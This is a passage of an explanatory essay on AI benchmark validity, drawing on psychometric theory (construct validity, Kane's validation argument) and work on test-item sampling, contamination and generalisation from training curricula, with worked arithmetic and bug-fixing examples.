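# Benchmark validity for AI systems: what makes a test set meaningful, and who can vouch for it

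## What a benchmark is and what it means for one to be valid

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Companies, researchers and governments run AI systems on benchmarks and use the scores to support claims about what those systems can do or how they behave. A typical example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning in which the task is to give short answers to the problems, and a response counts only if it exactly matches the stored answer. People then publish scores, usually to claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning.

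Most of the difficulty with benchmarks arises because nobody can directly observe abilities such as mathematical reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, contrasts benchmarks, which measure something abstract indirectly, with rulers and scales, which measure length and weight in definite metrics. A benchmark is valid if it measures what people think it measures. Psychologists have argued about validity for some seventy years, since tests of intelligence and anxiety have the same problem, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

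### A 200-question arithmetic test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its language model can do arithmetic, so an engineer writes 200 questions, called items. A short program compares each response with a file of correct answers, and the program and file together are the grader. In other benchmarks, the grader may be a person or a second model that reads the responses. The harness is the software that sends the model each question with some instructions, sets how long the model may work and whether it may use a calculator, and collects the responses. The model answers 184 questions correctly, so its score is 92%.

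The harness and the grader affect that number. If the model writes "1,204" and the file holds "1204", a strict grader marks the response wrong. If the harness supplies a calculator, the 92% no longer measures what the model can do without one. These risks are common. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part. About a fifth required a particular output format, which can cause a model that knows the answer to be marked wrong.

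The 200 items are a test set as long as the engineer keeps them out of training. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the classic arrangement, in which researchers train a model on one set of examples and score it on unseen examples with the same statistical make-up. A good score suggests that the model learned something general instead of memorising answers.

A curriculum slice (not a standard term in machine learning) is a part of the tasks or topics that a system trains through, picked out to test whether the system has learned that part. If a company trains a model in stages on addition, subtraction, multiplication, and then long division, the long-division stage is one slice. An ordinary held-out test set estimates performance across the whole mix, so the average can hide failure on one slice. If 20 of 200 test questions are long division, a model that fails all of them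 can still score 90%. A test on the slice alone would expose the failure, but it would not estimate how the model does at everything else.

The slice is also very close to what the model has practised, so it raises an old worry about coaching in school testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recall that a test whose scores rise with coaching is a decent measure of a pupil's intellectual functioning if coaching also improves that functioning in school, but that the rise counts against the test if coaching improves only test taking. For the long-division slice, this means checking that the model also improves on fresh problems with different numbers and wordings, and wherever else long division comes up.

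### Repeatable and still wrong

A construct is the ability or property that a benchmark is meant to measure but that cannot be observed directly. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people" that shows up in test performance. AI researchers apply the term to software instead, and this difference matters. Reliability is how far repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

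A measurement can be reliable without being valid. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too heavy gives a 70 kg person a reading of 73.0 every day, so it is perfectly reliable but always wrong. Someone could find the error by checking the scale against a known weight, but not by weighing the person again. Even after the scale is fixed, its owner would be misinterpreting a correct reading if they took it as a measure of fitness.

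In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) describes the same situation in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Many of these tests use a language model to play the customer. Caban argues that if the simulated customer behaves unlike real customers, the judges who score the conversations may agree perfectly, but their agreement is little evidence of how the agent would perform with real customers.

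Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency, a form of reliability in which scores on all the items rise and fall together, may lower a test's validity. An engineer could make the arithmetic test very consistent by filling it with single-digit additions, but it would then cover much less arithmetic.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the more hopeful argument that, because many benchmarks target mathematical reasoning, combining them should bring the estimate closer to the truth even if each has flaws. That works when the errors are independent, but it doesn't remove an error the benchmarks share, just as averaging ten scales that all read 3 kg too high gives a weight 3 kg too high. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, looks more like a shared error because it tends to raise scores wherever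 it occurs.

"Reliable" also has an engineering sense that causes confusion in policy documents. Researchers at Princeton, commenting on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), noted that NIST's risk framework defines reliability as the ability of an item to perform without failure over a given time. The "item" is a product, and a test can give reliable measurements of an unreliable product.

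### What psychologists mean by validity

In the early days of intelligence testing, psychologists commonly defined validity as the correlation between a test score and some outside criterion. This definition works for an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks and only cares whether the score predicts good work. It works much less well for a test of anxiety, since no single outside measure of anxiety is clearly better than the test. A committee of the American Psychological Association worked on the problem from 1950 to 1954 and came up with the term construct validity, which two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, explained in a paper.

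Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. To validate a test, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them. They give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But its scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results make ambition look like a poor explanation. They fit anxiety but don't prove it, because on Cronbach and Meehl's account researchers can adopt a construct but never prove it correct.

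They also wanted validity expressed as a degree instead of a yes or no, and showed how to put rough bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower bound on creativity's share is 0.60² = 36%. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation, which is a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test valid.

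Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, later combined the separate kinds of validity into one. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of what scores mean and how people act on them, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the items, the people who respond, and the context, so changing any of these can change what a score means. Messick named two threats to validity that affect every assessment. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge requires heavy reading, or too easy, as when some test takers already know the reading passage, which is a form of what is now called contamination in language model benchmarks.

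The testing profession largely adopted Messick's view. The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, as quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), define validity as how far evidence and theory support particular interpretations of scores for particular uses. Michael Kane turned the approach into a method for arguing step by step from a score to a claim.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought the field had gone badly wrong. They argued that for a test to be a valid measure of an attribute, only two things need to be true: the attribute exists, and variations in it cause variations in the results. Correlations may be useful clues, but they cannot make a test valid. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute produces the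 responses and spend less time correlating one test with another.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Borsboom and colleagues define what it is for a test to measure something, while Messick describes what justifies a person in thinking that it does. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, compares this to the difference between a true belief and a justified one, and also finds Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition too loose as it stands. If every change in the attribute must move the score and nothing else may move it, the best intelligence tests fail, because mood and motivation also affect results. If it is enough that some changes in the attribute move some scores, a measure of any distant effect of intelligence counts as a measure of intelligence. Larroulet Philippi concludes that nobody can judge an instrument without knowing what the research is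 for.

### What turns on the dispute for AI

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that under the causal view of validity, no test can validly measure "reasoning" in a language model if the word is only a name for a collection of independent abilities. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) adopts the causal definition of Borsboom and colleagues, which requires anyone with a benchmark to show that changes in the attribute itself cause the changes in score.

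In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that this asks too much. Research on the inner workings of language models has found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling where Paris is, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben also says Messick's approach gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means, and recommends returning to Cronbach and Meehl's. Researchers would first write down how reasoning should relate to abilities such as working memory, then build benchmarks for all of them and check whether the scores are related as predicted. This is easier with models than with people, because researchers can give a model any number of tests.

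The best-developed networks, however, describe human minds. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory does not predict. Either the benchmarks are bad or abilities are related differently in language models. Freiesleben admits there is no straightforward way to tell which, but would suspect the benchmarks first. That seems reasonable given how little validation most benchmarks get, though a researcher who always blames the benchmark could protect a wrong theory indefinitely.

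Messick's rule is the safest one for judging a claim about an AI system. The same 200 questions can be good evidence about one model and worthless for another that trained on them, so a benchmark's validity has to be judged again for each use. The causal view has much the same limit, since a mercury thermometer stops working below mercury's freezing point, and a benchmark may likewise work for one generation of models and fail for the next. The causal view is still very useful for prompting us to ask what, other than the ability, could have produced a high score.

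### Kinds of validity evidence

Writers on AI evaluation sort the evidence in slightly different ways, but these kinds come up again and again:

- Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the whole construct. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so scores on those questions could not support a claim about any of the three.
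- Criterion evidence concerns whether the score tracks an outcome that people care about for its own sake. Freiesleben's example is choosing a model to fill in tax forms by its reasoning score, which makes sense only if reasoning scores go along with skill at tax forms. When the outcome comes after the test, the evidence is predictive: January's scores against errors in April's tax returns, say.
- Convergent evidence concerns whether the score agrees with measures of the same or related abilities. A model's reasoning score should rise with its working-memory score if the theory links the two.
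- Discriminant evidence concerns whether the score stays independent of things it should have nothing to do with. On the theory Freiesleben uses, a reasoning benchmark that mostly ranked models by emotional intelligence would fail. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks.
- Ecological evidence concerns whether the test resembles the setting of actual use. In a study of customer-service agents that Caban describes, success rates shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

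Benchmark authors often give no evidence that their benchmarks are valid. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and that count was generous, since it included authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark may still measure what its authors hoped even if they never checked, though outsiders have no good reason to believe it does. The figures therefore don't quite support the conclusion in *The Benchmark Trap*, which draws on the same review, that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading.

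### Three statements inside one score

When the company announces that its model scored 92% and can do arithmetic, it is making three statements at once:

1. The run took place: this model received these 200 questions under these settings, and the grader marked 184 responses correct.
2. The score is correct for these items: the questions are sound, the stored answers are right, and the grader counted good responses as good and bad ones as bad.
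3. The score shows the ability claimed: a model that gets 92% here can do arithmetic in the sense that the company's customers will understand.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Logs can support the claim that the run took place, as can attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which program ran on which inputs. Neither shows that the score is correct. Caban cites a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A complete and accurate log of that run would still contain a bad score. To find the fault, someone has to examine the tasks, the scoring rule and the responses. Even a correct score doesn't establish whether the model can do arithmetic outside these 200 questions. The five kinds of validity evidence address that question.

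The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, offers evaluators guidance on running tests but puts building evaluations and interpreting results out of scope. That is a sensible limit, but an evaluator could follow every practice in the document and still have no evidence about what the score means.

The total score cannot distinguish between the three statements either. A result of 184 out of 200 could come from a model that makes occasional errors, from one that fails only at 16 long divisions, or from a flawless model graded against an answer file with 16 mistakes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues on grounds like these that evaluators should publish every item with every response, and offers a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that this is feasible. With such data,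 an outsider could quickly find the 16 mistakes and see whether the failures cluster in long division. However detailed, data on these 200 questions cannot establish whether the model would also get a customer's invoice right.

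## Stating what a score is supposed to show

Suppose the company now wants a language model to fix bugs in its billing software. An engineer could run three models on a popular coding benchmark and recommend the winner the same day. But if nobody wrote down what the winning score would be evidence of, they would have to decide when a manager asked. People who choose a claim after seeing the scores can easily end up with the claim that the scores appear to support best.

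So the engineer should write down four things before picking any tasks. The decision is whether the model may propose code changes, called patches, for an engineer to review. The construct is skill at repairing bugs. The scope is bugs that staff report in the billing service's Python code, excluding security holes and anything that requires a database change. The claim is that, given a bug report and the code, the model writes a correct patch for at least 60% of such bugs. Test results could show this claim to be false, which is hard to do with a vague claim like "strong at coding".

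*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* describes a measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in a population of instances. This template quickly shows what such a statement leaves out. Here the amount is a percentage, the concept is correct repair, the population is the bugs that staff report in the billing service, and an instance is one report with the code as it stood that day. A claim like "strong at coding" gives a concept but no amount, population or instances.

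The company may not need a construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) separates constructs from criteria, which people can measure directly. In its example, a model solves International Math Olympiad problems accurately, and someone might claim from this that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a criterion, or that it has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning, which is a construct. The second claim needs far more evidence because it's much further from what anyone measured. The share of billing bugs that a model repairs is a criterion, so the company doesn't have to settle whether the model really understands code. But it still has to decide what counts as a correct repair, and engineers may well disagree about that.

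### From a loose idea to a number

Hanna Wallach, Meera Desai and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft Research, take up this kind of disagreement in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They adapt a framework that Adcock and Collier published in 2001 for measuring things like democracy, and it has four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people might mean by a term.
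- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which connects the term to things that somebody could observe.
- The measurement instruments are the working parts, such as instructions for human annotators, classifiers, scoring rules and the formula that combines the results.
- The measurements are the numbers that come out.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and look in the research literature for language patterns that demean them, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in a response is then the number of times these patterns occur. The researchers build an instrument only after this, by deciding who will count the patterns, writing guidelines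 for the counters and running a pilot. They then apply it to a sample of responses.

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets different people criticise each. A disabled person can read the list of patterns and say that it should include calling disabled people "inspirational", but would have a hard time finding that omission in a scoring script. The definition also exposes choices that someone should have to defend. For instance, adding up the counts treats likening people to animals and likening them to furniture as equally demeaning.

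Wallach and colleagues say that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test, without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts. Mathematics benchmarks have a similar problem. MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research, so two models could rank in opposite orders on them without either benchmark being wrong. Even for copying from training data, which sounds easy to define, someone has to decide whether a match must be 30 or 50 tokens (word fragments) long and whether a translation counts.

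Wallach and colleagues address the objection that researchers already check their instruments against labelled data, replying that this is a single, very narrow kind of validity check. The labels can also rest on an undefined concept, since somebody had to decide what to label. They concede that adopting the framework will take a lot of work. A narrow engineering claim requires fairly little, though. "Fixing a bug" could mean that the error message disappears, that the underlying fault is gone, that nothing else breaks, or that the next engineer can read the patch. The billing team might require that the reported fault no longer occurs and that everything that worked before still works. The team would then add readability to the list of exclusions, where a manager can object.

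### Four links from a test run to a decision

A definition tells the team what to measure but not whether the result justifies letting the model work on the billing code. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument that someone states in full and then tries to refute. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the subject, explains the argument as four inferences, which Kane calls scoring (from a performance to a score), generalisation (from the score to performance in the test setting generally), extrapolation (from there to performance in real life) and decision (from real-life performance to a decision).

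Suppose the team gives the model 100 old billing bugs, and its patches pass the automated tests on 70 of them.

The scoring inference is the step from "the patch passed the tests" to "the patch fixed the bug". It assumes that the tests reject bad patches and accept good ones. If 7 of the 70 passing patches passed only because the tests were too weak to reject them, only 63 patches fixed their bugs.

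Generalisation is the inference from success on 70 of these 100 bugs to a success rate of about 70% on bugs of this kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this inference: the items are independent of the model (so the model did not train on them), they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. The average error on the test items, R̂(f), then estimates the expected error on new ones, R(f). With 100 bugs, the standard error of a 70% success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 79%. This narrowly supports the team's claim of at least 60%. If the true count is 63, the interval falls to about 54% to 72%, which does not support the claim. The statistical analysis could not have revealed this problem, because the error was in the scoring.

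Extrapolation uses a system's results on replayed bugs to predict how it will do on the ones that staff report next month. It assumes that the two groups are alike in whatever makes a bug hard, which is doubtful. Every old bug in the set has a known fix and a test that an engineer wrote after finding the fault, while a new report may be vague or describe something that isn't a bug.

The decision inference goes from "the model will fix about 70% of new bugs" to "let it propose patches". It assumes that good patches save more time than bad ones waste. If a good patch saves two hours of an engineer's time and a bad one wastes 20 minutes, the model saves an average of 0.7 × 120 − 0.3 × 20 = 78 minutes per bug. But if reviewers miss one bad patch in ten, 3% of all bugs end in a bad patch going live. If each of those takes 40 hours to clean up, the average cleanup time is 0.03 × 2,400 = 72 minutes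 per bug, which cuts the saving to 6 minutes. The benchmark doesn't measure how often reviewers miss bad patches.

Strong evidence for one inference doesn't make up for weak evidence for another, as Kane stresses. Even if each of the four inferences independently had a 90% chance of holding, the whole argument would have only about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to look for the weakest inference first, then narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. The billing team might narrow "this model can fix bugs in our code" to "the model's patches pass the tests on 61% to 79% of bugs like last year's", which it could defend.

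The argument can also fail more subtly, when two sound studies don't connect (Reynolds, 2026, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*). A developer may show that a base model answers legal questions from supplied texts. A law firm may show that its lawyers produce good memos when working with a product built on that model. Both studies concern "legal reasoning", but the firm's result doesn't rest on the developer's. Reynolds proposes that evaluators check whether the end of one study matches the start of the next in five respects: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Vendors of legal research tools, for example, advertised them as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built, but a later evaluation that Reynolds cites found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

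So if the billing team runs a month's trial with real bugs and real reviewers, the trial largely replaces the benchmark as evidence for the decision. The benchmark is then mainly useful for choosing which model to try.

Some specialists in educational testing think Kane's approach makes the word "validity" cover too much. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that supporting what a score means and defending what people do with it are incompatible concerns that should not share the name. The bug example partly supports Cizek, since evidence about the model can't settle how many hours of clean-up the company is willing to risk. Still, someone has to make that decision, and including it in the same written argument at least makes the cost assumptions visible. *The interpretation-use argument* notes another complaint, that Kane's approach is too flexible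 to be practical. Freiesleben and Zezulka try to fix this by supplying conditions for each inference, like the three for generalisation, that researchers can reuse across benchmarks.

### How often benchmark authors do this

The review by Bean and colleagues is the best available account of how benchmark authors handle these steps. It began with 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, three of which it covered only from 2020. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. The model GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that were not about what language models can do, that reported no benchmark results, or that needed media such as audio, which left 522. 29 experts read those and kept 445, also dropping papers that only repackaged older benchmarks.

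One expert coded each paper, and a second simplified the answers into categories. To measure agreement between experts, the team had 46 papers reviewed twice and got an average kappa of .524 over 30 questions. Kappa measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce. The team calculated it as (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where p is the share of matching answers and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of .524 means that two experts would agree about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question and 64% of the time on a question with four options. This is only moderate agreement, so a difference as small as 53% versus 50% in the results below means very little.

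| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested | 47.8% |
| Papers that offer any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that compare with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Papers that include a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Papers that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The figure for contested definitions is a share of the papers that give a definition, though elsewhere the paper describes it as a share of all benchmarks. On the first reading, only about 41% of all the papers define something whose meaning is widely agreed. But a contested definition isn't necessarily the author's fault. Nobody has an uncontested definition of "harmlessness", and an author who picks a definition and states it has done much of what Wallach and colleagues ask. The 21.8% of papers with no definition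 are a clearer failure. So is the scarcity of statistics, because without them readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

A review of published papers cannot show whether the benchmarks work, so the summary on Bean and colleagues' project page, that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters", goes further than their data. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential, and gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight. The automated screening may have removed relevant papers too. Above all, the review covers claims made by the benchmarks' creators, whereas many of the boldest claims come later from companies announcing scores.

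Bean and colleagues turned the findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure any parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for example by checking whether strict output formats cost a model points.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
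5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some items back.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and compare models statistically.
7. Study the errors to find out whether the failures come from the phenomenon or from something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, from the definition through to the tasks and the metric.

They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each item skipped. They apply the checklist to GSM8K and conclude that it is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning, since its creators say that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. BetterBench, a separate framework, covers a benchmark's whole life cycle.

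### Whether a benchmark can stand for general ability

That stretch from school mathematics to reasoning is a mild case of the generalization that Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) consider hopeless. The title of their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is just for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "general" vision or language understanding are similarly arbitrary and incomplete, and that adding more tasks wouldn't help.

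ImageNet and GLUE both had aims broader than their contents. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was meant to map "the entire world of objects". Its categories came largely from an existing English word database. About 45% of the images in one version came from the United States, compared with around 1% each from China and India. GLUE, a set of language tasks, was supposed to test general language understanding. Its creators collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then filtered them partly on practical grounds such as licensing. All the tasks they kept involved classifying single English sentences or pairs of sentences. Despite such limits, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

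The argument as stated is a bit too broad, because opinion polls are finite too, yet a poll of 1,000 people can describe a country of 50 million quite well. That works because the population is definite and the pollster can sample from it at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require language understanding, or a way to sample from them, so there is no defined population to which a high score on GLUE can generalise. I think this part of the argument holds, and it means that size alone can't fix the problem, since 10,000 tasks that researchers happened to have at hand are still not a random sample.

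One reply is to make narrower claims. Raji and colleagues recommend this themselves, asking for benchmarks of concrete, well-scoped tasks, and Salaudeen and colleagues show what it involves. They take GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and test broader and broader claims against the evidence in the paper that introduced it:

- For accuracy on multiple-choice questions in those sciences, the evaluator has to show that the items cover the subjects and that results carry over to other settings. Expert authorship helps with coverage, although some topics may be missing.
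- For answering scientific questions in general, the evaluator also has to show that GPQA scores predict success at it. Experts do much better than non-experts on GPQA, which is encouraging, but the paper doesn't compare scores with later performance or with real graduate exams.
- For general reasoning, the evaluator needs all of that plus evidence of construct validity. It is unclear whether GPQA measures reasoning or specialised knowledge and memory.

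A benchmark that fails to support the broadest claim can still be useful for the narrowest. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own judgements as subjective, and later studies could fill some of the gaps. The bigger weakness of this argument is that people broaden narrow claims. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce an example in which a developer presents GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning.

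The other reply is that many benchmarks together can show what one can't. ImageNet partly supports this. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. In another study that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, 16 models kept almost exactly the same order on other image collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence about which models classify images better, but poor evidence about how often a model will be right. This somewhat weakens Raji and colleagues' argument, since a dataset with arbitrary contents still ranked models well. But the evidence concerns image classification, which is much narrower than "visual understanding", and a company that wants to know how many bugs a model will fix needs more than a ranking.

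*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single estimate of capability and audits the result with Kane's four inferences. Extrapolation passes because, across 757 models, estimated capability rises with release date (a rank correlation of 0.880) and tracks two outside criteria. Generalisation is not established. Scoring fails because six of the nine benchmarks that the audit could check behaved differently for models from different release years, a pattern that can arise when newer models have had a chance to see the questions.

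The correlation with release date is weaker evidence than it looks, because exposure to test questions would also tend to increase over time. The outside criteria are more persuasive. Together, the results suggest that pooled benchmarks can show that newer models are more capable while exaggerating the difference. Pooling doesn't supply the missing population of tasks, so "general" in such an index still means general across the benchmarks it includes.

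## Choosing the test tasks, or a slice of a curriculum

The billing team has a list of what it wants to generalise to, which nobody has for "general" ability. Suppose its tracker holds 1,200 bug reports from last year and the team can test the model on only 100. The easiest choice would be bugs that already have a good automated test, but a model would probably look better on those than on the rest, because engineers tend to write good tests for bugs they understood well.

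### Drawing items from a list

Test designers usually start with a blueprint, a table that divides the domain by topic and difficulty and sets how many items should come from each cell. Suppose a team has 1,200 bugs to choose from, of which 600 concern invoices, 300 tax, 240 refunds and 60 currency conversion. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about five currency bugs, too few to show much about how a system handles them. The team could instead use stratified sampling and draw 25 bugs at random from each topic.

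If the model then fixes 20 invoice bugs, 18 tax bugs, 15 refund bugs and 5 currency bugs, it has fixed 58 out of 100. But 58% is a bad estimate for the whole year, because currency bugs make up a quarter of the sample and only a twentieth of the list. Weighting each topic by its share of the list gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 72% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% = 71%.

Difficulty is harder to plan for, since somebody has to guess it in advance. The team might estimate it from the hours an engineer spent on each fix. However, NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the institute's work on evaluation statistics, describes only a weak relationship between question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and the difficulty 22 language models had with the questions. The team should therefore treat difficulty labels as a first guess and revise them once it has results from a few models.

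There are other ways to choose items, and each supports a different kind of conclusion:

| Sampling | How the author chooses | What the score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gives every item on the list the same chance | A success rate for the whole list, with a margin of error |
| Stratified | Draws at random within each topic | The same, plus a rate for each topic |
| Criterion | Applies a rule, such as "reported by a customer" | A rate for items that meet the rule, if the author keeps them all or draws from them at random |
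| Targeted | Picks items by judgement to fill chosen parts of the domain | Findings about those parts, but no overall rate |
| Convenience | Takes what is at hand | A rate for those items only |

Targeted sampling is often the right choice. If the team wants to know whether the model ever corrupts tax records, it will learn more from 20 difficult tax bugs than from 100 random ones. Convenience sampling is much harder to defend, but 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied on it entirely. Only 17.1% used any random sampling.

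Convenience samples reflect choices that somebody else made for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, which is sensible when the aim is to find good young mathematicians. A model could do very well on these questions and still fail on the same problems with larger numbers. The benchmark's author could draw new numbers from the range that users meet, but would have to check that each problem still has a sensible answer.

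For claims about work in general, the nearest thing to a list of tasks is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) starts from its 923 occupations and 18,796 task requirements, and narrows these to 2,131 tasks in 287 computer-related occupations. The researchers wrote test tasks for each core skill, then calculated what share of workers in jobs using that skill had jobs the tasks represented. This shows which jobs the tasks relate to, but one bookkeeping task is very little evidence of how well an agent does a bookkeeper's job.

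*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares existing benchmarks with the labour market in a similar way. It maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to 1,016 US occupations and finds that programming makes up a much larger share of the benchmarks than of employment or economic value. An average score across these benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide to how well agents do American work as a whole.

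### Testing a slice of a curriculum

A curriculum slice usually comes with a generator, a program that fills templates with random numbers to produce as many problems as the trainer wants. After training a model on long division, a company could test it on the training problems, on new problems from the same generator, or on a skill left out of training. The same model can score very differently on these tests.

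In the late 2010s, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a game in which a program generates each level and the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels.

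| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45% | 66.79% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.51% |
| 4,000 | 90.18% | 78.35% |
| 16,000 | 89.24% | 87.58% |
| Unlimited | 90.87% | 90.04% |

Ranking these agents by their scores on the training levels would have put the worst one first. The agent with 100 levels could apparently memorise them, while the one with 16,000 had to learn something closer to the game itself. A pass on trained items therefore shows only that the model can reproduce what it practised. A failure is more informative, because a model that can't do the problems it trained on has almost certainly not learned the slice.

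In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the work to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to finish one level to reach the next. The agents became good at the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress", but when the researchers shuffled the order, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Training a model through a fixed sequence of stages and testing it on the same sequence could mislead in the same way.

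A pass on new items from the same generator is much better evidence, but it covers only what the generator varies. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that had learned to run right and dodge things would pass on unseen levels too. Only moving the coin would distinguish it from an agent that had learned to look for coins. Generated items may also differ from real ones. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes matching generated levels to human-designed ones as a challenge. For long division, the equivalent challenge is generating numbers that look like the ones on customers' invoices.

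Researchers have since built finer versions of these tests for language models. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 generators for mathematics problems, each with a difficulty setting, and used them to make matching training and test sets. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems at a time by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Then they tested it on progressively more distant problems:

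- **Same generator, same difficulty.** On a type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points from a base of 30%. In geometry it rose by 31 points from a base below 15%.
- **Same generator, harder problems.** Logic puzzles still gained 53 points, but geometry gained only 8. An example of a harder problem is counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an octagon.
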